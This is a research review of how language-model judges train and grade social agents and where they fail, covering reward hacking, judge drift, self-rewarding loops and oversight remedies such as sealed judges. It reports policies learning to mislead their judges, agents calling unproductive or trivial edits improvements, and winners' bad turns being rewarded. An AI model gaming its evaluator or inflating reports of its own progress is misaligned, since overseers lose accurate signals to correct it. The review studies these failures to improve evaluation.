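| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.83 | 7.05 | 7.75 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.19 | 7.49 | 8.05 | 0.56 |
| People | – | 5.80 | 5.89 | 0.09 |

The model judges' scores rule out one kind of reward hacking, in which the agent learns only to exploit a quirk of GPT-4o. If that had happened, the agent should have improved much less under judges from other companies. Its average gain over imitation was 1.14 points under the other four judges, slightly more than the 1.05 points under GPT-4o.

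But judges from different families can share errors. The gain that each judge reports can be written as

reported gain = true gain + shared error + the judge's own error.

Adding judges averages out their individual errors but not errors they share. The five judges' scores show an average gain of 0.72 points from the two extra rewards. The average would be the same if the true gain were 0.72 and the judges shared no error, or if the true gain were 0.1 and they all overrated the new behaviour by about 0.6, so their agreement can't distinguish the two cases.

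The human scores are closer to the second case, with a gain of only 0.09. But people rated just 28 conversations per agent. If scores have a standard deviation of 2, the margin of error on the difference is about one point, so the human data are also consistent with a true gain of 0.72. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting a gain of that size would take about 120 conversations per agent. Four annotators from the research team scored the conversations blind, after agreeing on how to rate five examples.

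People did rate both reinforcement-learning agents above a SOTOPIA-π agent trained for comparison, which they gave 5.41. Sotopia-RL scored higher than that agent by 0.97 with GPT-4o and by 0.48 with people, so people confirmed about half of the gain, a similar share to that in SOTOPIA-π. GPT-4o's figures match its averages for the full set of hard episodes, so the two sets of scores may not cover the same conversations. If they don't, the difference between them is only a rough estimate of the judge gap. GPT-4o's scores also correlated more strongly with people's for Sotopia-RL (0.87) than for the SOTOPIA-π agent (0.67), the opposite of the pattern in the earlier study.

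One error the judges may share is a preference for longer replies. Sotopia-RL's utterances averaged 77 words, compared with 52 for the agent trained on the goal reward alone and 37 for the one trained by imitation. Yu and colleagues read this as a sign of richer conversation, because such training often fails by collapsing into short, templated replies. Their data rule out that collapse but don't show whether the judges rewarded useful content or just more text. Having the same judges score a sample of replies before and after the padding is cut would help answer that question.

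The results vary more across partners than across judges. Sotopia-RL gained 1.48 points over imitation with GPT-4o as the partner, but only 0.38 with DeepSeek-V3 and 0.17 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With Claude, its average over all seven dimensions fell from 3.35 to 3.24. Changing the partner also can't reveal a fault in the judge, since GPT-4o graded all five pairings.

The judge did detect one harmful effect of the training. On the full set of scenarios, the score for keeping secrets fell from −0.09 after imitation to −0.61 for Sotopia-RL. The reward covered the exchange of knowledge but not secrecy, so training gave the agent little incentive to withhold information. The overall average does not show this drop because other dimensions rose by more.

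### Three methods from 2026

Later methods use more elaborate rewards but still rely on language models to both train and grade the agents. *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes OMAR, in which one model plays every participant in a conversation and learns from all the roles at once. SocialRL, by Wang and colleagues, rewards every turn as well as the outcome. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* has the agent write a strategy before each reply and rewards both.

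| Method | Who supplies the reward | Who grades the result | Did people check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMAR | GPT-5 for social episodes; the rules for Werewolf games | GPT-5-Chat | No |
| SocialRL | A language model that writes and applies its own criteria, plus an outcome score | A DeepSeek model | Yes, they rated 100 dialogues to test the automatic scores |
| Hierarchical reasoning | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, which is also the partner | In part: three graduate students compared training variants on 50 dialogue contexts |

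OMAR has the least independent evaluation. At the end of each social episode, GPT-5 scores every participant on SOTOPIA's seven dimensions, and the total becomes that participant's reward. Another version of GPT-5 then compares the trained agent with its rivals. Jiang and colleagues point out that the agent improved even more on five traits that weren't part of the reward, such as compromise seeking and empathy. This makes it less likely that the agent learned only to satisfy the wording of the original seven dimensions, but it could still have learned a style that GPT-5 models generally rate highly, since text that gets a high score for relationships will probably get one for empathy too.

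In the Werewolf experiments, the reward came from the game's rules. Players on the winning side received 1 and those on the losing side 0, with a reduction for players eliminated early. The trained model raised the werewolves' win rate from about 55 to 72 per cent, a result that doesn't depend on any judge's opinion. Yet reward hacking was still a serious problem. One side always wins, so training also reinforced the winners' bad utterances, such as repeated game instructions or sentences that mixed languages. Jiang and colleagues had to add a GPT-5 filter that removed the credit from such turns, and to stop training early when too many turns failed. A correct final result therefore isn't enough to reward each utterance correctly, and the filter put a model judge back into the training loop.

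The hierarchical method separates the roles better, because Claude supplies the rewards and GPT-4o gives the final grades. A habit that only Claude overrates shouldn't raise GPT-4o's scores. Claude estimates progress towards the goal before and after each reply. If the estimate rises, the reply scores the share of the remaining distance it covers, so a rise from 6 to 8 covers two of the remaining four points and scores 0.5. If the estimate falls, the reply scores the share of progress lost as a negative number, so a fall from 6 to 5 scores about −0.17. The method then maps the range from −1 to 1 onto the range from 0 to 1, which turns these scores into rewards of 0.75 and about 0.42.

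Claude can give different scores to nearly identical dialogues, so when the goal scores for several candidate replies vary little, the method rewards the replies for following the agent's strategy instead. This reduces the influence of random errors but doesn't help with a consistent bias, which can produce large and stable differences between replies.

The trained agent scored 7.65 on the hard scenarios, compared with 6.97 for GPT-4o. The hierarchical-reasoning study justifies using GPT-4o as the grader by citing SOTOPIA-π as evidence that GPT-4o's scores correlate highly with people's. But SOTOPIA-π tested GPT-4 rather than GPT-4o. It found that GPT-4's scores correlated least with people's for the most heavily trained agent, and warned that GPT-4 overestimated agents trained this way. Three graduate students chose the best strategies and replies from different versions of the new method.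 Their choices support the method's way of combining its two training stages, but don't test its lead over GPT-4o.

SocialRL has the most detailed reward. After every turn, a language model writes two to four yes-or-no criteria for each of six dimensions: progress towards the goal, strategic positioning, sensitivity to the other person, consistency with the character, coherence, and the quality of the turn. The score for a dimension is the share of its criteria that the utterance passes. The reward for turn *t* is

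R(t) = 0.3 · Σ w(t, i) · (share of criteria passed in dimension i),

and the final turn also receives the outcome score. The model sets the weights *w* according to the stage of the conversation, giving more weight to rapport early on and to the goal in the middle. Suppose an utterance passes one of three goal criteria and everything else. If the goal has a weight of 0.1, the weighted sum is 0.93, and if it has a weight of 0.4, the sum is 0.73. The model therefore decides at every turn how much friendliness is worth compared with progress.

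Yes-or-no criteria make the reward easier to inspect, but the model writes them after reading the utterance it will judge, so it may choose criteria that fit what the agent said. Writing the criteria first, from the scenario and the preceding conversation, would prevent this.

An example from SocialRL shows how much the outcome score can depend on a debatable rule. Ethan wants Benjamin to play a board game faster without spoiling the mood. When the untrained model plays Ethan, Benjamin suggests a one-minute limit, and Ethan gets 0 for his goal because the solution wasn't his. When the trained model plays Ethan, he proposes a timer, Benjamin suggests ninety seconds, and Ethan gets 1. The relationship improves equally in both conversations. A person who cared only about the pace of the game might have called both successes.

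In Wang and colleagues' human check, the correlation between automatic and human scores was 0.82 for individual turns, 0.93 for goal achievement and 0.95 for changes in the relationship. These correlations are high, but a high correlation across a mixture of dialogues can hide the kind of gap that SOTOPIA-π found. For example, suppose half of the dialogues come from an untrained agent and half from a trained one that people rate 1.4 points higher. Suppose also that the judge matches people exactly on the untrained agent but adds 1.4 points to every score for the trained one. Half of the improvement in the judge's scores is then false, yet if human scores for each agent have a standard deviation of 2, the correlation over all the dialogues is still 0.96. Reporting the average human and automatic scores for each agent separately would expose the error.

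## What happens over repeated rounds

SOTOPIA-π stopped after two stages of training, too early to show whether the judge gap keeps growing, levels off or gives way to a real decline. Human supervision is expensive, which gives developers a reason to run longer loops. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a closed cycle in which a model gathers or writes its own training data, selects the best, trains on it and evaluates the result without human correction. Each round builds on the previous one, so the judge's errors in one round affect the data for the next.

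### Selecting on an imperfect score

Suppose that an agent holds many negotiations and a judge scores each one. The score is the sum of two parts,

J = Q + E,

where Q is the true quality of the conversation and E is the judge's error. The developer keeps the 20 per cent of conversations with the highest scores and trains the agent to reproduce them. In a normal distribution, the top fifth lies on average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean. This number, *i*, is called the selection intensity. It follows that

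rise in score = i · σ_J,

change in quality = i · (σ_Q² + ρ · σ_Q · σ_E) / σ_J,

where σ_J = √(σ_Q² + σ_E² + 2ρ · σ_Q · σ_E). The σ's are the spreads (standard deviations) of score, quality and error, and ρ is the correlation between quality and error. The table gives three cases, all with an error spread of 1.

| Spread of quality | Correlation of quality and error | Change in score | Change in quality |
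|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1.98 | +0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1.57 | +0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | +0.94 | −0.31 |

When the conversations' quality and the judge's error vary equally and independently, half of the rise in score reflects better quality. When the conversations differ less in quality, error contributes more to high scores, and only a fifth of the rise reflects better quality. If the judge also tends to overrate the worse conversations, the score still rises but quality falls.

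These could be three successive rounds of one training run. Early on, the car seller learns to answer questions and state its price clearly, which helps the buyer and raises the score. Once it does this in nearly every conversation, quality varies less. The easiest remaining way to raise the score may then be a habit such as restating the buyer's feelings at the start of each turn, which the judge overrates and the buyer finds tiresome. The developer sees the score rise every round, by about 4.5 points in total, but quality rises by only 0.99 over the three rounds, no more than it had after the first.

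Quality falls when ρ, the correlation between quality and error, is below −σ_Q/σ_E. If the quality spread σ_Q is 0.5 and the error spread σ_E is 1, quality falls only when ρ is below −0.5. If the spreads are equal, quality cannot fall, because a correlation cannot be below −1.

Repeated selection alone doesn't lower quality. Quality falls only if the agent produces new behaviour that raises its score at the expense of quality. Selection does make quality and scoring error negatively correlated among the surviving conversations, because a poor conversation needs a large error in its favour to survive. When quality and error have equal spreads, the correlation within the top fifth is about −0.64. But a surviving conversation that scores a point higher than another is still half a point better on average, just as before selection.

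The calculation assumes normally distributed scores, a large pool of conversations and an agent that fully reproduces the average of what it trains on. It also treats all the error as learnable, not just the judge's consistent biases, so real changes per round should be smaller. Because the spreads and correlations are assumed too, the table shows that a fall is possible but not how often it happens.

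### A stronger model in place of the truth

Researchers need to measure true quality throughout training to detect a fall in it, but people can't rate every version of a model. In 2023, Gao and colleagues used a stronger model's scores as a stand-in for true quality. They trained a weaker judge on the stronger model's labels, then used the judge's scores as rewards to train a policy. As training went on, the policy's scores from the weaker judge kept rising, while its scores from the stronger model peaked and then fell, a pattern known as reward over-optimisation.

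In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with newer models. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored replies to general instructions from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of these scored replies to train judges based on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned in writing first. Each judge then provided the rewards for training small policies for up to 1,200 steps, while the reference judge scored the policies' replies to 1,000 separate prompts.

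Before training any policy, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge agreed with the reference judge on 738 fixed items, using Krippendorff's alpha.

| In-loop judge | Agreement on fixed items | Reference judge's scores during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, given a rubric for each prompt | 0.897 | Declined |
| 8B, trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 0.893 | Rose |
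| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Declined |
| 8B, reasoning, but not trained on the reference judge's | 0.860 | Declined |
| 4B, trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 0.859 | Rose |

Agreement on the fixed items did not predict what happened in training. Two judges had almost identical agreement, 0.859 and 0.860, but the reference judge's scores rose for policies trained against one and declined for those trained against the other. They also declined for policies trained against the judge with the highest agreement. The in-loop scores didn't reveal the decline, since most policies eventually received close to the full 9 points from their own judge. Among judges that didn't reason, a larger model allowed a higher peak and delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving too far from the original policy didn't prevent it either.

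A fixed test can miss important errors in a judge because training changes the kind of reply the judge scores. Suppose a judge wrongly gives full marks to one unusual kind of reply, which makes up 1 in 1,000 of the test items. The error hardly affects the judge's measured agreement. But if the policy starts producing such replies, training may reinforce them until the policy writes almost nothing else, and the judge will then be wrong nearly every time.

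A fall in the reference judge's score was a useful warning, but a rise did not show that quality had improved. Liu and colleagues read 100 replies from one of the apparently successful policies and found that it had learned to mislead the judge instead of serving the user. Its replies also scored well on a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and several changes to the reference judge's instructions failed to solve the problem. The in-loop judges in these cases had learned from the reference judge's reasoning, so a policy that exploited their weaknesses could also exploit those of the reference judge.

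*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a similar problem in a self-improving agent. The optimiser that revised the agent found phrasing that raised the judge's scores, although nothing in the record of earlier revisions pointed to this. The researchers also refined the prompt of a code-quality judge over six rounds, checking it against 54 expert-labelled sets of code, but failed to improve it. In one case the tuning had fitted the judge to the ten calibration examples rather than to human judgement in general.

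### Judges that change along with the agent

The judges in Liu and colleagues' experiments stayed fixed while the policies trained. If the developer also retrains the judge, its score in round *t* becomes

J_t = Q + E_t + b_t,

where b_t is its leniency towards every conversation and E_t is its error on a particular one. If *b* rises by 0.6 between rounds, so does the average score, even if the agent hasn't changed. The order of the conversations stays the same, so a developer who keeps the top fifth will still keep the same ones.

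Greater leniency does more harm when the developer uses a fixed pass mark. If quality and error have equal spreads, about 34 per cent of conversations would now reach a mark that 20 per cent used to reach. On a scale with a maximum, leniency also gives more conversations the top score, so the judge can no longer tell them apart.

Here, judge drift means a change in how a judge scores the same material. *PromptOps* (2026) instead uses the term when a fixed judge comes to agree less with people because the cases it sees have changed. The fixed judges that policies learned to exploit would count as drifting only under the *PromptOps* definition.

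In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues used one model as both agent and judge. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written replies and 1,630 examples of how to score replies. The model then wrote four replies to each new prompt and scored each reply out of 5 three times. The researchers paired the replies with the highest and lowest average scores for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. The retrained model wrote and scored the replies for the next round.

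Both the agent and the judge improved. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of everyday requests where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the model's win rate rose from 9.9 per cent before self-training to 15.4 and then 20.4 per cent. The researchers themselves rated answers to 50 instructions without knowing which model had written them, and also found that the trained model's advantage over a baseline model grew. As a judge, the model agreed with people about which of two replies was better 78.7 per cent of the time before self-training and 81.7 per cent after two rounds.

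This is direct evidence that a self-grading loop can improve, at least for two rounds. The size of the improvement is less certain because the average answer more than doubled in length, from 1,092 to 2,552 on the benchmark's measure, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced the comparisons. Accuracy also fell slightly, from 57.5 to 53.1 per cent on a set of difficult science questions and from 35.5 to 31.9 per cent on a set of factual questions.

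*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) extended the loop by training the judge on its own judgments. Llama 3 8B wrote replies, scored them, and then acted as a "meta-judge", comparing pairs of its own judgments of the same reply to decide which was more accurate. The meta-judge soon developed a bias towards higher scores. When two judgments gave different scores, it chose the one with the higher score 63 per cent of the time in the first round and 98 per cent in the second. Training on those choices taught the judge to give higher scores.

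Over two rounds, the judge's average score for replies from the original model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. That model had not changed, so the increase is due to drift in the judge, not improvement by the agent.

The agent's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 still rose from 22.9 to 39.4 per cent over four rounds. A self-rewarding loop with the same length control but no judge training reached 35.5 per cent. Although the judge's scoring scale deteriorated, its ability to choose between replies did not. Its agreement with GPT-4 on one set of pairs rose from 51.5 per cent before self-training to 57.4 per cent. Its agreement with human rankings also improved at first, but the improvement didn't last. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds. They report that its bias towards whichever judgment came first prevented a third round of judge training, and that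 scores so close to the maximum made further progress hard to detect.

### Gains that stop or reverse

The self-rewarding loop in the Meta-Rewarding study also levelled off on Arena-Hard, a set of harder questions. Its score rose from 23.2 to 26.3 to 28.2 per cent, then fell to 27.3. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the final drop is consistent with no change.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, found a larger reversal. Their method, DICE, also lets a model grade its own replies, but without a judging prompt. The reward for a reply *y* to a prompt *x* depends on how much more likely the latest training has made it:

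reward = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)),

where π is the current model, π_ref is the version before that training and β is a constant. If training has doubled the probability of one reply and halved that of another, their rewards are about 0.69β and −0.69β. DICE also subtracts a penalty for length. As a baseline, Chen and colleagues ran a loop similar to Self-Rewarding, in which the model scored its replies through a judging prompt. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

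| Starting model and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, judging prompt | 18.20% | 20.30% | 21.80% | 16.86% |
| Llama 3 8B, DICE | 18.20% | 25.08% | 27.55% | 20.61% |
| Zephyr 7B, judging prompt | 12.69% | 15.36% | 14.14% | 13.95% |
| Zephyr 7B, DICE | 12.69% | 19.03% | 20.71% | 14.02% |

In the Llama 3 loop with a judging prompt, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell by almost five points in the third round and finished below its starting value. The benchmark has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 20 per cent has a margin of error of almost three points either way. Sampling error would therefore not easily explain the drop from round two, but it would easily explain the difference from the starting value. Without the adjustment for length, the win rate fell from 22.42 to 19.78 per cent in the third round, still well above its starting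 value of 15.50.

The cause is unclear. DICE, which uses no judging prompt, dropped even further, so a flaw in the prompt can't explain everything. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed. Repetition can do damage even when the model doesn't judge its own outputs. When they trained Zephyr for a second round on the same fixed set of preference data, which it had neither generated nor graded, its win rate fell from 13.40 to 4.96 per cent. Llama 3 showed no such fall.

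*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) tested this kind of explanation. A model converted images of tables into structured text and revised its output eight times using a judge's feedback, and the researchers compared the results with correct answers. On a collection of financial tables, similarity to the correct table fell from 0.792 to 0.772. It fell by just as much when they removed the judge's comments and only told the model to improve its previous output. On another collection there was no net change either way. The repeated rewriting seems to have caused the decline, so a fall in quality in a loop with a judge doesn't by itself show that the judge caused it.

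### Ratings that rise without training

A model judge's ratings inside a loop can drift away from human ratings even if no model's parameters change. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 revise 23 personal essays for college applications. One copy scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, and another copy rewrote it. After five revisions, people with a background in the humanities rated the essays using the same rubric. Three people rated each essay, and nobody saw two versions from the same sequence of revisions.

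The in-loop ratings rose and then held steady, while the human ratings levelled off and fell at the last revision. The exception was grammar and punctuation, where both kept improving. For depth, detail and style, the human ratings either stopped improving after the first revision or fell over the last few.

A separate copy of GPT-3.5 that saw only one essay at a time gave ratings close to people's, so the problem wasn't the judge's ability to assess a single essay. The gap between the judge's ratings and people's appeared when the author and the judge could see the same earlier rounds, and it was wider when they shared three rounds than when they shared one. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that the shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. They used the same model for both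 roles throughout, so the experiment can't show whether two different models with a shared history would have the same problem.

The effect was weaker with GPT-4. Its in-loop ratings were also too high, but human ratings rose towards the end. For evaluators of social agents, it matters in practice whether the judge reads a finished episode afresh, as in SOTOPIA, or follows the same agent through several attempts with its own earlier advice in context.

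### Edits without improvement

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the instructions that a model reads before a conversation begins. Each of 54 runs began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new version, tested it in conversations and either adopted it or declared that it had finished. In some runs the goal was to become "better", and the model could decide what that meant.

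Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped on their own in all their runs, usually after a few versions. GPT-4o stopped in only one of its nine runs, and Stroganov let one of the others continue to 101 versions. Some changes were trivial. Version 50 of GPT-4o's prompt kept the eight sections of version 49 and swapped words such as "Enhanced" for "Unbounded", but the accompanying note described a significant improvement. Grok-4 added "health literacy" to a list and called the result "a genuine step forward".

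To check the claims of improvement, Stroganov took questions that the models had used to test their changes and generated new answers under the old and new prompts. The model that had written the prompts compared each pair of answers in both orders, without being told which prompt had produced which. A verdict counted only if it was the same both times.

| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No consistent verdict |
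|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

For GPT-5.1, the old prompt beat the new one 8 times to 3, mostly because the new prompts led to longer and vaguer answers. That suggests a real decline, but the sample is small. If the old and new prompts were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23 per cent of the time. For the two Claude models, most of the new prompts' wins came from the first change, which replaced an empty prompt. Of the six later changes, two were judged better, two were judged worse and two received no consistent verdict.

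GPT-4o's row shows no improvement, but its prompts may have stopped improving or GPT-4o may have failed to detect the improvement. The superficial edits support the first explanation. The second is possible because each model judged its own prompts, and GPT-4o's verdict flipped in all 20 comparisons when the order changed. A judge that always chose the answer in the same position would produce the same result, however much the answers differed. A judge from another model family, or a few human raters, could show which explanation is correct.

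### Loss of variety

A loop can also narrow a model's behaviour. Selection does this by design. In the earlier calculation, the scores of the top fifth of conversations vary less than half as much as those of the full set. Training a model on its own output can narrow its behaviour even without a judge. *Sampler Drift and Learning Error in Self-Distilled Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes how repeatedly training a model on its own samples reduced diversity, amplified rare events and shortened answers. The models, which generate several words in parallel, were working on school mathematics problems.

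Variety matters more in negotiation than in arithmetic problems with one right answer, because the best move depends on the partner. An agent that trains only with patient buyers, where firmness works, may stop conceding altogether. Its average score with those buyers will rise, but it will do worse with impatient ones. An evaluation that uses the same patient buyers would not detect this decline.

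### Updates that pass every check

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that accepting an update only if it improves the score doesn't protect true quality over repeated rounds, even if the check for improvement is always right about the score.

Their construction uses 2*k* tasks and a time limit. The measured score counts the tasks that a program solves within the limit, and the true score counts all the tasks that it eventually solves. The first program solves every task, but too slowly to count. Each update makes the program fast on one more task and makes it fail on another. With ten tasks, so that *k* is 5, the results are:

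| Updates so far | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

After *i* updates, the measured score is *i* and the true score is 2*k* − *i*. Every update raises the measured score, so the check accepts it, but over *k* updates the true score drops from 2*k* to *k*. This happens without anyone trying to deceive the check, because it doesn't count successes that arrive after the time limit.

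Under the theorem, updates that are each safe by the measured score can add up to harm because that score leaves something out. If every update raised the true score, the whole series would too. Moser and colleagues prove that a harmful series of this kind exists, not that ordinary training tends to follow one, and they say their results don't rule out self-improvement.

Evaluations of social behaviour similarly miss effects that appear after an episode ends. A SOTOPIA episode lasts at most 20 turns, while the benefits of a good relationship may come months later. Suppose that each update helps the car seller close more deals within the episode but leads a few more buyers never to return. Every update would pass a check based on finished episodes, even if the seller earned less over the year.

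### Telling the patterns apart

The in-loop score can rise under several of these patterns, and a single run can show more than one. Telling them apart requires different comparisons.

| Pattern | Comparison that reveals it | Clearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Score inflation | In-loop scores against an outside standard | GPT-3.5's essay revisions, with human raters (Pan and colleagues) |
| Stagnation | Successive versions of the agent, by an outside standard | The last round of self-rewarding on Arena-Hard (*Meta-Rewarding Language Models*) |
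| Judge drift | Successive versions of the judge on the same material | The rise from 4.1 to over 4.7 (*Meta-Rewarding Language Models*) |
| Loss of variety | The range of outputs in each round | Models trained on their own samples (*Sampler Drift and Learning Error in Self-Distilled Masked Diffusion Language Models*) |
| True decline | Earlier and later quality, by an outside standard | Table recognition, checked against correct answers (*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*) |

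Self-loop degradation is harder to establish than any one of these, because quality has to fall by an outside standard while scores from the agent's own model family hold steady or rise. Among the studies that used people as the outside standard, the essay experiment comes closest, but human ratings fell only at the last revision and GPT-3.5 itself never changed. Some of Liu and colleagues' runs also fit, because they trained Qwen policies with Qwen judges and a stronger model detected the decline. But the Llama policies declined too, so the problem didn't depend on a shared family. In the DICE study, quality fell in the third round, but Chen and colleagues don't report whether the loop's own scores kept rising.

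None of these experiments trained agents over many rounds of social episodes. Most used general requests, and the essays, though personal, involved no partner who could reply. Stroganov's models wrote some socially demanding test questions. About 19 per cent of GPT-5.1's questions in the "better" runs involved a crisis such as self-harm, and 21 per cent of Claude Opus 4.5's raised ethical dilemmas, but routine requests were the largest group for every model. SOTOPIA-π had people rate social episodes after training, but its two stages produced real improvement along with score inflation, rather than a decline.

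In social loops, unlike in these experiments, the partner may also be training, so true quality can change even if the agent and the judge stay the same. In OMAR, one model plays every role. If such a model learned to concede early, its sellers would meet buyers that also conceded early. Their quick, friendly deals could keep scoring well without showing how the seller would do against a buyer who held firm.

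## Checks from outside the loop

A buyer that never trains alongside the seller would expose that weakness. Most remedies for drift likewise keep something outside the training loop, such as the partners, the judge, the record of results or the decision to adopt a new version. Researchers have mostly tested these remedies on robots, prompts and document review, not on social agents.

### A judge hidden from training

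Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Keep or Roll Back?*, proposed a framework called SEALEDLOOP for robots and self-driving cars that learn from their own experience. An in-loop judge guides training as usual. A sealed judge, whose data, settings and schedule stay hidden from training, decides whether the new policy replaces the old one. Three definitions follow:

reported gain = in-loop judge's score for the new policy − its score for the old one, on the loop's own data

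sealed gain = sealed judge's score for the new policy − its score for the old one, on hidden data

judge gap = reported gain − sealed gain.

If both judges score the same episodes, this gap is the amount by which the in-loop judge's overrating grew during the update. If they score different episodes, it also includes a transfer gap, the difference between the agent's real improvement in training conditions and in new ones. Suppose the in-loop judge's scores for a car seller rise by 0.8 with the patient buyers it trained on. Human ratings of the same conversations rise by 0.5, while human ratings of conversations with unfamiliar buyers fall by 0.1. The judge gap is 0.9, of which 0.3 is judge error and 0.6 is the transfer gap. A more accurate in-loop judge would remove only the judge error.

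SEALEDLOOP runs the new and old policies under the same hidden conditions, one pair of runs at a time. After each pair, it updates an interval for the average difference, calculated so that frequent checking doesn't raise the error rate. It accepts the new policy if the whole interval is above zero and rejects it if the whole interval is below. If the budget runs out first, it keeps the old policy. The chance of accepting a policy that is no better is at most 5 per cent per decision.

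In simulated driving, the sealed judge used a rule-based score to assess policies in Boston, a city not used in training. When the loop's own learned judge decided which policies to keep, it kept three new ones in six runs, and all three drove worse in Boston. In a further 15 rounds, every new policy did worse in Boston, but even a judge that made no errors on the loop's own data would have kept eight of them. On pairs of policies with known results, the sealed judge accepted 11 of 12 real gains and none of 59 losses.

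A sealed test can miss small gains when the loop's own data are a good guide. In one driving loop, the score rose from 0.638 to 0.674 with the sealed test and to 0.649 with the learned judge. It reached 0.689 with a test that used true scores on the loop's own data, because that test also accepted small gains that the sealed test left undecided. In simulated robot-arm tasks, success rates rose by about the same amount with the sealed judge as with the loop's own classifier.

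These sealed judges could check success by rule, which is impossible for most social behaviour. People would have to replace them, and the 5 per cent limit would then apply to what raters prefer, not to qualities they miss. A road test by Huang and colleagues is closer to what a social evaluation would need. Two versions of a driving policy took the same route back to back in random order, and the safety driver didn't know which was which. On the main route, one version got further in all six pairs, though neither finished.

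### Rules for accepting an update

A hidden judge still needs a rule for turning scores into a decision. Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, describe a family of rules that accept a new version only if

average score of new version − average score of current version ≥ τ, and

score of new version in category *c* ≥ anchor in category *c* − η, for every *c*.

The margin τ guards against updates that look better by chance. The tolerance η limits how far the score in any one category can fall below an anchor, which can be the score of the current version, the score of the starting version or the best score so far.

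The choice of anchor matters because small losses add up. Suppose the tolerance is 0.3 points on SOTOPIA's secrecy scale and every update lowers the score by 0.25. If the anchor is the current version, every update passes, and after six updates the agent has lost 1.5 points. The second update would fail if the anchor were the starting version. A starting anchor with a tolerance of 0.5 points would have rejected Sotopia-RL, whose secrecy score fell by 0.52.

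Hamm and Zhang tested the rules on a small model that repeatedly rewrote a prompt for six kinds of arithmetic and geometry problem. Without a check on each category, accuracy in some category fell more than 20 percentage points below its starting level in 13 of 30 runs. Average accuracy had risen in all 13, and the loss was gone by the final prompt, so an evaluation at the end would have missed it every time. There was no such loss in 30 runs with the starting or best-score anchor. Average accuracy rose by 44 points with no margin or category check, 37 with the starting anchor and 34 with the best-score anchor.

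The current-version anchor also prevented these losses in 15 runs, but those runs accepted only about four updates each. In simulations with 300 decisions and strong conflict between categories, the current-version anchor allowed a large loss in 20 to 58 per cent of runs, compared with under 1 per cent for the other two anchors.

The formal guarantees need far more data than developers usually collect. With 100 items per category, the simulated loops accepted one update in 18,000 runs. None of the guarantees hold if the model judge has an unknown bias. Rules based only on which of two versions is better can also lead back to an earlier version, as they would with the three car-selling strategies.

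### Results recorded outside the agent's account

A judge that reads only what an agent writes may be unable to determine what the agent achieved. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent edit a website to increase sign-ups. A simulator on a separate network that the agent couldn't reach counted sign-ups by a fixed group of artificial visitors. The researchers compared three ways of deciding whether to keep an edit, using runs of six rounds each.

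| Who decides | Accepted edits that brought no gain | Final sign-ups (start: 33.3) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 56% | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that reads the files and changes | 44% | 86.7 |
| The recorded sign-ups | 0%, by definition | 113.0 |

The agent described its edit as an improvement in all 54 rounds, though 56 per cent of the edits brought no gain. The stronger model also rejected 37.5 per cent of the edits that did help. But when the task was to meet five requirements visible in the files, such as including an email field, it accepted no unproductive edits, so its difficulty came from missing information, not careless reading.

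With three runs per method, the differences in final sign-ups are uncertain. The researchers also wrote the formula that turned page features into sign-ups, and the judge didn't know its weights. A judge that understood real customers well could still have failed the test, so the 44 per cent doesn't estimate how often such judges are wrong about people. The recorded outcome was also imperfect because it rewarded the agent for removing email verification, which may simply let in more worthless accounts.

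Social agents also produce results that a developer can record separately, such as payments, repeat dealings and written apologies. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) uses wins in hidden-role games this way. Training rewards agents for working out other players' roles and influencing group decisions. The system records wins but leaves them out of the main reward, so a developer can use the win rate to check whether better social scores lead to success in the game.

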